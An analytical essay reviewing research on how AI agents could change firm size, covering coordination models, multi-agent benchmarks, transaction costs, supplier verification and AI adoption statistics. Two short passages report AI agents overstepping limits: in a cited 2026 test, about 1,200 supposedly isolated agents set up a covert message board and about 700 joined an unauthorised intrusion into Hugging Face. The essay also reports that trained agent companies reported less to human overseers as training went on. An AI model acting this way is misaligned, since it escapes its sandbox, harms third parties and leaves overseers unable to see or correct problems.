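Imas and colleagues separate two things that AI could improve. Competence is how good a firm's members are at the tasks themselves, and it raises output per member by the same proportion at every size. Coordination is how well they work together, and it sets how output per member changes as the firm grows. In the worked example, a firm with *m* members, competence *L* and average coordination *y* has an output per member of

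*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*),

where φ is 7/4. The exponential is the gain from dividing up the work, which comes quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The term (1 + *m*)^*y* is what members gain by building on each other's output, and 1/(1 + *m*) is the attention they lose by having more colleagues.

If *y* is below 1, output per member rises with size, peaks and then falls. At the peak, the proportional gain from dividing the work a little further, φ/(1 + *m*)², equals the net loss from having more colleagues, (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*). Solving for *m* gives the rule for the best size already mentioned, with *y* for coordination:

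*m* = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1.

Skill doesn't affect the best size because *L* has dropped out, but small gains in coordination have very large effects.

| Average coordination *y* | Best size *m* | Size class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | micro |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | small |
| 0.95 | 34 | small |
| 0.99 | 174 | mid-sized |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | large |
| 1 or more | no limit | |

The best size roughly doubles each time the gap between *y* and 1 halves. It falls in the mid-sized range, from 100 to 499 members, when *y* is between about 0.983 and 0.997. Under this formula, steady progress in coordination would quickly move the best size through that range and above it.

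The formula is only an illustration, and Imas and colleagues admit that its shape is ad hoc. When coordination is good, it also gives an output per head that varies little across a wide range of firm sizes. At *y* = 0.99, a firm with 1,000 members produces under 1% less per head than one with the ideal 174, and a firm with 16 produces 7% less. A good customer list could easily make up for either difference. Poor coordination hurts large firms much more. At *y* = 0.75, a firm of 60, ten times the best size, produces no more per head than someone working alone.

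### Four kinds of AI

The example economy has fourteen people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six are writers with the opposite scores, and two are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but have a coordination of 0.97 against everyone else's 0.75. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which punishes imbalance: a firm of coders has a competence of 1.8, and a half-and-half team has 5. Adding one coordinator to six specialists raises the best size to seven. The coordinators would come last in any test of individual skill, yet they earn 2.41, nearly ten times what they could get outside these firms. (All pay here is in units of what it costs to run one copy of an AI.)

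AI then becomes available as a worker that firms can copy without limit. There are two markets, a large one where buyers will take almost any amount and a niche one where they want at most 200 units. Imas and colleagues distinguish four regimes, the last being artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Regime | What AI can do | Large market | Niche market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | about as good as the average person at tasks and coordination | AI firms of about seven, some with human specialists, and a human team | AI firms of about seven |
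| Supercompetent AI | beats everyone at tasks, coordination still average | AI firms of about seven, with human coordinators | human teams of six and a little AI |
| Supercooperative AI | average at tasks, coordination above 1 | one giant AI firm | human teams of six or seven, mixed firms of about nine |
| ASI | beats everyone at tasks, coordination above 1 | one giant AI firm | human teams of six and a little AI |

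Even with supercompetent AI, which is better than any human at every task, the typical AI firm has only seven members. Coordinators become scarcer than specialists and earn more (0.48 against 0.39). A giant firm appears only when the coordination parameter exceeds 1, but it then appears even if the AI is mediocre at the tasks.

When coordination is below 1, a growing market fills up with more firms of the same size, but above 1, doubling a large firm's agents more than doubles its output. Suppose coordination is 1.1, so that output in a very large firm grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.1. Two firms that split the market then need about 6.5% more agents between them than one firm would, and ten firms need about 23% more. The single firm therefore has the lowest costs and takes the whole market.

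In the niche market, the giant can't sell enough to benefit from its size, and people keep working there because their labour is cheap. In the ASI case, two human teams of six supply 165 of the 187 units sold, but each specialist earns 0.27, down from 4.15 before AI. They stay because the alternative pays 0.25. In a separate run, Imas and colleagues raised the alternative pay to 1, and every human-only firm disappeared at once when AI coordination reached about 0.85, well before any giant could form.

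The example has only one enormous market and one tiny one, so it could hardly have produced anything but one giant and a scattering of tiny teams, a result that closely resembles the barbell forecast. Once coordination is above 1, demand limits a firm's size, so a mid-sized market would presumably support a mid-sized firm. Unlike today's mid-sized firms, that firm would have its market to itself.

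Even a giant firm need not keep adding agents. Once coordination passes the threshold, further improvements can let fewer agents serve the same buyers, so the number of agents falls while output rises. If competence improves first and coordination later, firms would shrink, then grow very large, then shrink again.

Payroll data would miss most of this, because *m* includes AI agents. The giant firm in the large market has no employees, so American statistics would group it with freelancers as a business without staff, and only sales data would show its size. Imas and colleagues therefore want statistical agencies to record what firms spend on payroll and on computing for AI agents.

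They call these outcomes scenarios, not forecasts, and expect regulation, competition among AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to stop any one firm from taking over. The model also assumes that an outsider could always offer to replace the whole industry on better terms, so a giant firm earns no profit. A real giant with customers, data and lawyers would be harder to replace, so the model can explain why a giant might form but is little use for predicting how it would behave.

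### Limits that bind people but perhaps not machines

The idea that AI coordination could pass 1 assumes that the limits on human coordination come from people rather than from organisations, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents*. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers could in principle build them without any wish to shirk, which would make much supervision unnecessary.

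AI agents could help firms grow within their own industry. The agents' work generates data that can make them better at the job, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of its agents. Most of an experienced employee's know-how, by contrast, is lost when she retires. The firm that produces the most would learn fastest, so its mid-sized rivals would fall further behind every year.

Firms could also spread into other industries. An AI system trained in one trade may do well in another, and cheaper coordination would let one company combine many unrelated skills. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which an economy of specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms operating across industries. This may be the greater danger for a mid-sized specialist, since its strongest new competitor could come from an industry it never watched. Hadfield and Koh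 add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not hurt consumers.

Their point about shirking looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and set up their own message board. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employer would still need supervisors for agents that can organise themselves on this scale for a purpose nobody gave them.

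Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, look at supervision directly. They start from Garicano's hierarchy, which Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, summed up in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Each worker in their model can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up and takes the rest to an expert, called a solver. Each request uses a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so a solver can support

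*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. With *h* at one half, a solver can support four workers who solve half their problems alone, or ten who solve 80%.

The effect of AI depends on how many problems it can solve. Suppose an expert takes half as long to answer a question as a worker takes to attempt a problem (*h* is one half), people's knowledge is evenly spread from 0 to 1, and AI can solve 42.5% of problems, which makes it comparable to an ordinary worker. The best experts then leave their human teams to direct AI agents, which are cheaper but need more help. The very best expert goes from leading about eight people to leading three or four agents, while the weakest experts get larger teams. If AI can solve 85% of problems, the experts who direct it can each handle about 13 agents, and the least knowledgeable people take their questions to an AI solver instead of a human one. If AI can only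 give advice and can't do the work itself, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, and a small firm of novices could operate without employing an expert.

Firms have only two layers in Ide and Talamàs's main model, so it describes teams better than companies. But it challenges the clean split that Imas and colleagues make between skill and coordination. In the hierarchy model, more knowledgeable workers ask for less help, so one expert can lead more of them. Firms with larger teams then need fewer layers. To reach about 1,000 workers, a firm needs five layers below the top with teams of four but only three with teams of ten. By Williamson's arithmetic, if 90% of what the top intends survives each layer, workers carry out 59% of it in the taller firm and 73% in the flatter one. If this is right, more skilled AI could make large firms cheaper to run even without a breakthrough in how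 agents work together.

### How well AI agents work together

Imas and colleagues judge that current AI is well short of the threshold. In tests from 2025 that they cite, teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost context in handoffs or checked their work badly. Adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps must be done in order. They also cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that output grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling a team raises output by only 39% to 60%. The coordination score in their worked example plays the same role as this power, and using Ord's range for it gives a best size of two to five agents.

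That calculation assumes that φ is accurate, and Ord's estimate leaves out the time that a team saves, which Imas and colleagues concede is a large part of its value. But newer experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a model to work as a small company. A chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files and a message board, work against a deadline, and all receive the same reward for the joint result. The table shows the scores, in percent, on five of the benchmarks.

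| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| DRACO (research) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| IMO-ProofBench (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (software) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

A company with eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Results improve with every hire on work that divides easily, but proofs go best with four, and on the hard software tasks eight hires do worse than one agent.

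Most of that gain came from using more computing. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much text as the whole company, it recovered about four-fifths of the improvement. Eight agents that worked without communicating, plus a ninth run of the model to pick the best answer, came within a point of the company on average. The company's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote as much, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. A business with impatient customers would pay for that speed, but it falls far short of rising returns to size.

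Other work shows the same general pattern. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rises and then falls as a team of copies of one model grows, and the text the agents generate and read grows with the square of their number. Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, became 27% less accurate at logical reasoning when the team went from one agent to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports early gains and then diminishing returns in teams of agents that build web software. Giving each agent a fixed role, limiting which agents communicate with each other and putting a coordinator in charge kept the overhead down.

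The trained companies developed a similar layer of middle management by themselves, although their teams had nine members and AI agents supposedly lack the human limits on attention. Early in training, every specialist reported to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive began to hire lead engineers, whose share of hires on software projects rose from about 1% to 11%. Specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as a colleague's, and the chief executive relied mostly on the lead to find out how things were going. But the lead also did about twice as much building as anyone else, and coordination made up 6.5% of its actions, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

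There are two good reasons to expect improvement, however. First, training can improve coordination. It raised these companies' average score on tests they had not trained on from 46.3% to 51.8%, whereas putting two other models into the same company structure without that training lowered their scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Second, the leading laboratories already run much larger groups of agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Such groups may do better in mathematics than elsewhere, because a proof is easy to check and thousands of agents can try different routes without much discussion. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Imas and colleagues cite, estimated that coordination among agents contributed under 10% to recent breakthroughs.

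The theory is about how much a whole firm can produce, but these experiments measure only how well a team does one job. A company that answers 300 customers' unrelated questions can run 300 agents that don't communicate. Nothing in the benchmarks suggests it couldn't run 300,000 and spread the cost of its software and brand over all of them. In the model, every additional member strains everyone else's attention, but a real company can divide itself into units that work separately, as General Motors did with its car divisions. Poor coordination among agents therefore protects mid-sized firms less than the formula implies. It protects them most where the parts of the work depend on each other, as in large engineering projects.

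### Local knowledge, liability and shared mistakes

Even perfectly coordinated AI agents can't use knowledge they don't have. A regional building supplier may survive because its staff know which contractors pay late and which site foreman always orders too little cement. A large, distant competitor would have to learn this, and much of it has never been written down. Ide and Talamàs weaken this argument by treating AI as a technology that can learn unwritten know-how from examples and apply it anywhere, but that works only if the examples exist. If the supplier's calls and invoices already pass through an AI system, its local knowledge is becoming data, and whoever holds that data may gain the advantage. If the knowledge stays in people's heads, the competitor can still hire those people, or one of them can set up alone with a few agents. Local knowledge therefore protects local businesses,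 but gives them no particular reason to be mid-sized.

Legal liability could be a stronger constraint. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that let people and companies sue and be sued. Lawmakers could make a registered person or company legally responsible for whatever an agent does. But courts rarely hold anyone responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and a broad instruction such as "make $1 million" makes such acts more likely. Alternatively, the law could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with assets of their own that a court can seize.

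Whether people must sign off on AI agents' decisions matters for firm size. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each of which makes 20 decisions a day that need a human signature, and each signature takes one minute. The signatures would take about 3,300 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 400 people. Human attention would again limit the firm. Without the signature rule, strict liability might favour large firms, because they could insure themselves against their agents' mistakes more easily than mid-sized firms could.

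A firm's managers may also not hear about a problem in time. Zarov and colleagues tested how their AI companies behaved when something was wrong. The agents almost always refused to take part in harm, but as training went on they reported less to human overseers in two of three scenarios, an AI takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, about a doctored safety report, reporting dipped and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward never covered reporting to outsiders, though they did not test this. If larger AI organisations also report less to humans, the people legally responsible for them would know less about problems, and regulators would know even less.

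Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Ten human accountants will usually misread a contract in different ways, so their errors partly cancel out, but ten copies of a model may misread it identically. By a standard formula, if the errors of *N* agents have a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.2, eight agents count as 3.3, a hundred count as 4.8, and no number counts as more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether adding more would help or run into such a ceiling. Internal review in a giant AI firm is therefore less reliable than review by the same number of independent reviewers. Zarov's companies held more and more peer reviews as training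 went on, but the reviewer was always the same model as the author.

Hadfield and Koh worry about what happens when such errors spread through the economy. Their example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Shared errors are a drawback of running a giant AI firm, but smaller firms don't escape them. A thousand five-person firms that rent the same model could all make the same mistake at once, just as a giant running a thousand copies of it could. The remedy is a greater variety of models, and a mid-sized firm adds to that variety only if it builds or chooses a different model from everyone else.

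## How AI changes the cost of buying from other firms

A firm that can't coordinate a thousand AI agents can still buy the finished work from another firm. If AI makes suppliers easier to find, compare and check, a company of 300 people can buy much of what it now does itself, and a specialist with five employees can sell to customers who would otherwise never have heard of it. Large firms would then lose some of the advantage that cheaper internal coordination gives them.

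### What buying costs

Transaction costs come on top of the price, and a firm can't avoid them just by signing longer contracts. Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that a long contract saves repeated negotiation, but the further ahead buyers commit, the less they know about what they will want. Employment reduces this problem because a worker agrees to follow instructions within limits, and the manager settles the details later. Coase thought this flexibility mattered much more for labour than for goods, since a buyer can usually specify goods in advance.

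Suppose a manufacturer needs its manuals translated. An agency charges 80, and finding the agency, agreeing terms and checking the work cost another 40. The manufacturer's own staff could do the job for 100, plus 20 for a manager's time. Both options cost 120. If an AI agent cuts the agency's extra 40 to 10, the agency is cheaper by 30, and the manufacturer stops translating its own manuals.

### The Coasean singularity

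*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do most of this extra work at very low cost. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring suppliers are mostly office tasks that firms now pay people to do. An agent can collect dozens of quotes at once and keep many negotiations open for months, because its time costs little. It could also draw on the experience of millions of deals, which would help a small firm that buys a warehouse once a decade from a seller who sells one every week. Some purchases that used to take too much work would become worthwhile.

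They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay intermediaries or use big matching platforms, as in freelance hiring and business procurement. Agents should also do better when the buyer's wishes are simple. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one cares about dozens of things and may struggle to list them. For a company, ordering steel of a stated grade is a simple case, and choosing an advertising agency is a harder one. Firms already buy most of their steel, which limits how much work agents would move outside the firm at first.

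Shahidi and colleagues are careful about the consequences. They predict large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but not whether firms will end up larger or smaller. They also list several ways in which agents could make markets work worse:

- When AI makes job applications nearly free, employers get too many and find it harder to choose. The same could happen to a company that used to receive five bids for a contract and now receives 500, all well written.
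- Sellers may respond to better-informed buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers, and it largely failed to.
- An agent may misread its instructions, or a seller may learn to manipulate it.
- One person can run many fake identities, so buyers will need better ways to tell who is behind an offer.

Firms could all end up worse off even if each has good reason to use agents, so Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. The experiments they cite are mostly about hiring, such as AI job interviews and AI help with applications, and provide little evidence about whether a manufacturer will close its translation department. Congestion could even favour large suppliers, if a buyer with 500 good-looking bids chooses among the suppliers it already knows.

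Buying also complicates responsibility. According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a firm may have to defend work that AI helped produce as its own action. Suppose a lender with 200 employees buys credit scores from one company and an agent from another to combine those scores with other data. When a rejected customer complains, the lender and its two suppliers may each be able to explain only part of the decision. A comparison of prices and contract costs leaves out this problem.

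### A cost model for many small suppliers

Klein and Wieczorek model firms that rely on many suppliers at once. They founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for such firms, so they stand to gain if firms follow their reasoning, and they disclose this. The most useful part of the paper is their account of when relying on many suppliers would fail.

In the model, the total cost of coordinating suppliers is the sum of integration, verification, and governance costs. Integration means keeping the suppliers' systems connected, verification means checking that the work is correct, and governance covers audits and permissions. Klein and Wieczorek assume that governance costs the same per task however the suppliers connect, so the comparison depends on integration and verification.

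Linking every supplier's system directly to every other's takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links for *n* suppliers, or 190 for twenty. If they all use one shared protocol, an agreed format for requests and results, they need only 20. Adding a twenty-first supplier takes 20 new links without the protocol and one with it. Klein and Wieczorek's main example of such a protocol is the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools.

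The figure of 190 links is a worst case. A firm whose cleaner, accountant and web designer never deal with one another needs only three links, with or without a protocol. A protocol saves the most when suppliers have to pass work among themselves, which is also when checking is hardest.

Many companies have tried to connect all their software through a central hub, but the hub's rigid shared formats broke whenever one program changed. Klein and Wieczorek think AI agents will do better because language models can translate between formats. If one supplier uses "delivery date" for the day goods leave the warehouse and another uses it for the day they arrive, a model may work out the difference. But they concede that when agents fail, they tend to produce a wrong result, which takes more work to catch than the error message older software would have returned.

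Checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs

*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*²,

where *b* and *d* are the prices of two kinds of check. The first term covers checks on each supplier's work by itself. The exponent γ is near 0 if one set of tests serves everyone and near 1 if each supplier needs its own. The second term covers checks that the suppliers' results agree with one another, and *q* is the chance that a task needs them. It contains *k*² because the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of suppliers.

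The table gives the cost per task when *b* and *d* are both 1 and γ is one half.

| Suppliers in the task | No cross-checking | One task in ten needs it | Half of tasks need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 44.5 | 204.5 |

Klein and Wieczorek's result depends on one condition: the cost of checking must grow more slowly than the number of suppliers in a task. Without cross-checking, four times as many suppliers only double the cost. If one task in ten needs cross-checking, the cost rises more than ninefold. A γ below 1 is therefore not enough. Each time the number of suppliers in a task doubles, the chance of needing cross-checks also has to fall by more than half. (Klein and Wieczorek also describe *q* as the share of suppliers whose work must agree. In that case the term should contain *q*², and at *q* = 0.1 cross-checks among 20 suppliers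 would cost 4, not 40. The cost would still grow with the square of *k*.)

Market research and draft documents meet the condition most easily, because people can review them before relying on them. Agents that read a customer database and only propose changes to it should also be cheap to check. Bank settlement and safety-critical control systems fail the condition because their parts must agree exactly.

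Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 without deriving it, and that they haven't tested their forecast against long-run data on firm sizes. Their early evidence is anecdotal, such as reports that new tools take little effort to connect through the protocol. The model also requires a machine-readable description of how a company works, which most companies don't have because much of what they do exists only in people's habits and memory.

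### Fast and slow knowledge

The model compares two ways of using many suppliers and leaves out the cost of doing the work in-house, so it can't show by itself that firms will shrink. Klein and Wieczorek base that conclusion on how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

They accept that AI could make large firms easier to run, because less information would get lost between layers of management and each manager could supervise more people. But they think this is enough to make firms grow only where their knowledge stays useful for years, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. In medicine, law, compliance and software, a firm has to keep rewriting its tools and procedures. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year to keep up with employment law in 30 countries. A specialist with 200 clients needs to recover $2,500 from each, while a 300-person firm that did the work itself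 would pay the full $500,000. The firm can also replace a poor supplier more easily than a poor department.

They therefore expect firms in slow fields to consolidate and firms in fast fields to break up. In fast fields, they predict a few very large companies that route work and a great many tiny specialists that do it. Companies that do both, as many mid-sized firms do, would lose out.

The $500,000 example explains why a mid-sized firm would buy, but it is less convincing for a very large firm, which can spread the cost over its 200 subsidiaries. Klein and Wieczorek reply that larger firms have more old systems to update and that this burden grows faster than the firm does, but they don't measure it. The specialist could also be mid-sized itself, since a company that tracks the law in 30 countries for 200 clients might well need 150 people.

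Klein and Wieczorek also soften their forecast. Someone has to answer for an agent's mistakes, and that can cost far more than the computing. If an agent signs a $1 million contract with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that loses all of it, the expected loss is $1,000, while the computing may cost a few dollars. They expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "Trust Boutiques", which sell a promise to take responsibility for work done by agents. These firms would need far fewer employees, so by the falling-share test, the middle would lose jobs but might keep its sales.

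For software, AI makes it cheaper both to buy and to build. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers who wanted AI for accounting or law used to buy a complete package because connecting separate parts cost more. Once agents can connect the parts, customers will pay only for those that remain hard to assemble. But according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), coding agents also help customers write the software themselves, which pushes them towards building instead of buying. A vendor can still offer updates, support and a product that already works with other systems. Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to write small programs for a single use and throw them away. Firms would be making these programs instead of buying them, which weakens Klein and Wieczorek's case that firms will do less for themselves.

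### What earlier information technology did

Researchers have asked for decades whether computers make firms larger or smaller. Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, studied the shift of American economic activity towards smaller firms after 1975 by comparing each industry's investment in information technology (IT) with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. In industries that invested more in IT, the average firm later became smaller, and the effect was strongest two to three years after the investment.

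Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries*, followed 549 large firms for eight years. Firms that used more IT were much less vertically integrated (they owned fewer successive stages of production) and slightly more diversified. But less integrated and more diversified firms already had a higher demand for IT, so the technology may not have caused all of the difference.

Forman and McElheran (2018), in *Firm Organization in the Digital Age*, had a better test because they could see where factories sent their goods. They used Census records for more than 5,500 American plants in 1992 and 2002, before and after the commercial internet spread. Plants that made more use of IT to deal with outside companies sent less of their output to other plants in the same firm. An increase of one standard deviation in this use, a typical difference between plants, cut the internal share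 by roughly 8%. IT for coordination inside the firm had no effect on that share. To check that the internet caused the change, they used local telecoms costs and the IT investment of related plants to isolate differences in adoption. The published paper, *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age*, also supports a causal effect, though its size varied between plants. But the typical effect was small. The internal share was only 14% in 1992, so an 8% cut is about one percentage point.

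French data suggest the opposite effect on the largest firms. In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2020) used records of hardware and software spending for all French firms and found that larger firms used IT more intensively than smaller ones in the same industry. They argue that IT eases the organisational problems that come with size, so it is worth more to a big firm. In their model, the fall in IT prices after 1990 accounts for about half of the rise in market concentration. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that cheaper IT can explain much of the change. This fits the American evidence that proprietary software helped the leading firms in each industry.

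These findings can all be true because they measure different things. Suppose an industry has 100 firms with 20 employees each. Later it has one firm with 1,000 employees and 199 firms with five. The average firm has shrunk from 20 employees to about 10, while the largest firm's share of jobs has risen from 1% to about 50%. One researcher would report that firms got smaller and another that the industry became concentrated. A firm can also buy more of its parts from other firms while gaining market share, so less vertical integration doesn't have to mean a smaller firm. According to *Competitive Environment and the Relationship Between IT and Vertical Integration*, the average level of integration across the economy had risen over 25 years, even though firms with more IT were less integrated.

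Whether a technology leads firms to buy more from other firms also depends on what it does. A company that ships goods can use its own trucks or hire a carrier. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard 2003) studied how on-board computers affected that choice in the United States between 1987 and 1997. Some features monitored drivers. Drivers who also unload and sort goods are hard to supervise, because a manager can't easily tell whether a truck is late because of careful unloading or a long lunch. Monitoring made these drivers easier to manage, so shippers used their own trucks more. Other features reported a truck's location and let dispatchers talk to the driver, which helped them find loads for the return trip. Outside carriers are better at finding these loads because they know many customers, so shippers hired carriers more often.

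In an earlier paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2000), Baker and Hubbard also found that the computers led fewer drivers to own their trucks, which suggested larger firms and fewer independent contractors. They warn that trucking may not represent other industries. But AI agents have both sets of features, since the same system can review every call an employee makes and find spare capacity among 500 suppliers.

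### When both costs fall

Coase recognised in 1937 that the same invention could make firms larger or smaller. He listed the telephone among the changes that tend to make firms larger, because it helps managers organise work at a distance. In a footnote, he added that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than it reduced the cost of organising work within firms.

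In the translation example, doing the work in-house and buying it from the agency both cost 120. If AI saves 10 on the manager's time and 10 on dealing with the agency, both options cost 110 and the boundary doesn't move. If AI instead halves these two costs, doing the work in-house costs 110 and buying it costs 100, so the work leaves the firm. The agency translates more cheaply than the manufacturer's staff, so the two options can start at the same total only if dealing with the agency costs more than managing the staff. Halving the larger cost saves more. Work that a firm's own people do more cheaply, perhaps because they know the product, would move in-house.

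This implies that if AI improves coordination within firms and buying between firms at a similar pace, specialists would gain wherever they are better at the work. It is hard to tell whether progress will be that even. Agents still coordinate badly in teams, which holds back the largest firms, but there is little direct evidence yet on how well agents buy complex services. The effect on mid-sized firms also depends on their starting size. A company with 130 employees that starts buying in its payroll, translation and customer support might end up with 95, dropping out of the 100-to-499 class with its sales unchanged.

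### Who owns the marketplace

Buying cheaply from other firms may also depend on a protocol or marketplace that one large company owns. Klein and Wieczorek call this danger a "thick waist". They picture the economy of agents as an hourglass, with customers at the top, specialists at the bottom and a thin shared protocol in between. If the company in the middle also controls identity checks, ratings, prices or the choice of who gets each job, it can charge everyone who uses the protocol. Open standards reduce the risk, but only if no supplier controls them or adds private extensions.

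Suppose a firm with 300 employees has $60 million in sales and $4.8 million in profit, and half its sales come through one marketplace. If the marketplace's owner raises its fee by ten percentage points and the firm can't pass the increase on, the firm loses $3 million, more than 60% of its profit. The firm could leave, but if the marketplace owns its ratings and order history, it would have to start again without them.

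Control over the agents matters as well. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent is easy to set up and has better data, but it can steer buyers towards the offers that pay the platform most. As MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out, a user can't tell whether an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products. An independent agent would be a safer adviser, but platforms are already using lawsuits, website rules and terms of service to keep outside agents away. They have a fair complaint, since these agents use data that the platform pays to collect and protect. Shahidi and colleagues think regulators should require platforms to work with outside systems and should protect access to essential infrastructure, while taking care that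 large companies don't shape the rules to suit themselves. (One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which runs a very large marketplace. They state that the views are their own.)

Klein and Wieczorek think a company that captured the position between customers and specialists would have a strong incentive to take over liability too, because this would help it extract more money from the specialists. It would then look much like the integrated firm that agents were supposed to replace. Coase defined a firm as a place where a manager's decisions, rather than prices, determine who does what. A marketplace owner that assigns each job, sets the pay and prescribes the method directs thousands of specialists in much the same way, though official statistics would still count each of them as an independent firm.

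## Which firms adopt AI and which gain from it

AI can only make a firm easier to run, or its suppliers easier to deal with, if the firm uses it. Most American firms still don't use AI, and large firms use it more often than small ones. That head start could widen the gap between the largest firms and the rest, or it could end once AI is cheap enough for their rivals.

### What it costs to start

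Some of the cost of AI, such as subscriptions and computing, grows with use. The rest is a fixed cost, which a firm pays before it gets anything back and which depends little on how much it sells. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, describe this as the time and money spent on reorganising production, dealing with data security and training employees. A firm may also have to put its records in order and hire people who understand the tools.

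Suppose this work costs $300,000 and AI then saves 1% of sales each year. A company with $1 billion in sales saves $10 million in the first year, far more than it spent. One with $40 million in sales and perhaps 200 employees saves $400,000, which is $100,000 more than it spent. One with $5 million in sales saves $50,000 a year and needs six years to recover the cost. On these numbers, the largest firm adopts first, the mid-sized firm soon follows, and the small firm waits.

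For simple tools, though, the fixed cost has almost disappeared. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments by 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. Firms that first bought AI in 2019 started at about $50 a month, while those that started in 2024 paid about $20. In 2025, 63% of the firms paying for AI spent $40 a month or less. Almost any firm could afford that, yet only 17.7% of the firms in the study had ever paid for an AI service by the end of 2025.

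The figure was 26.1% among firms with employees and 15.3% among those without, and employers were ahead at every level of revenue. Having staff to use AI therefore seems to matter more than having money, which favors a firm of 300 people. But payment data mostly capture $20 subscriptions, which buy something different from a $300,000 project.

New firms also find it easier to start using AI, perhaps because they have no old procedures to rewrite. Of the small firms that opened in 2019, 1.2% paid for AI from the start, and that share took more than six years to reach 10%. Of those that opened in 2025, 6.5% paid from the start, and the share reached 10% in about six months.

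### How adoption varies with size

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives the best comparison of AI use by firm size. Every two weeks the Bureau asks 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The software developer Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

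| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Mid-sized firms are not falling behind in adoption. Firms with 100 to 249 employees use AI more than every smaller size class and less than the largest, and firms with five to nine employees use it least. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the survey's special AI questions, calls this pattern J-shaped.

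The top class includes both mid-sized firms and much larger ones. About 0.9% of US firms have 250 or more employees and about 0.3% have 500 or more, so roughly six in ten firms in the top class are mid-sized. If the largest firms use AI more than the rest of the class, about 35% of all firms with 100 to 499 employees probably use it. This is an estimate because the Bureau doesn't publish a figure for exactly this band.

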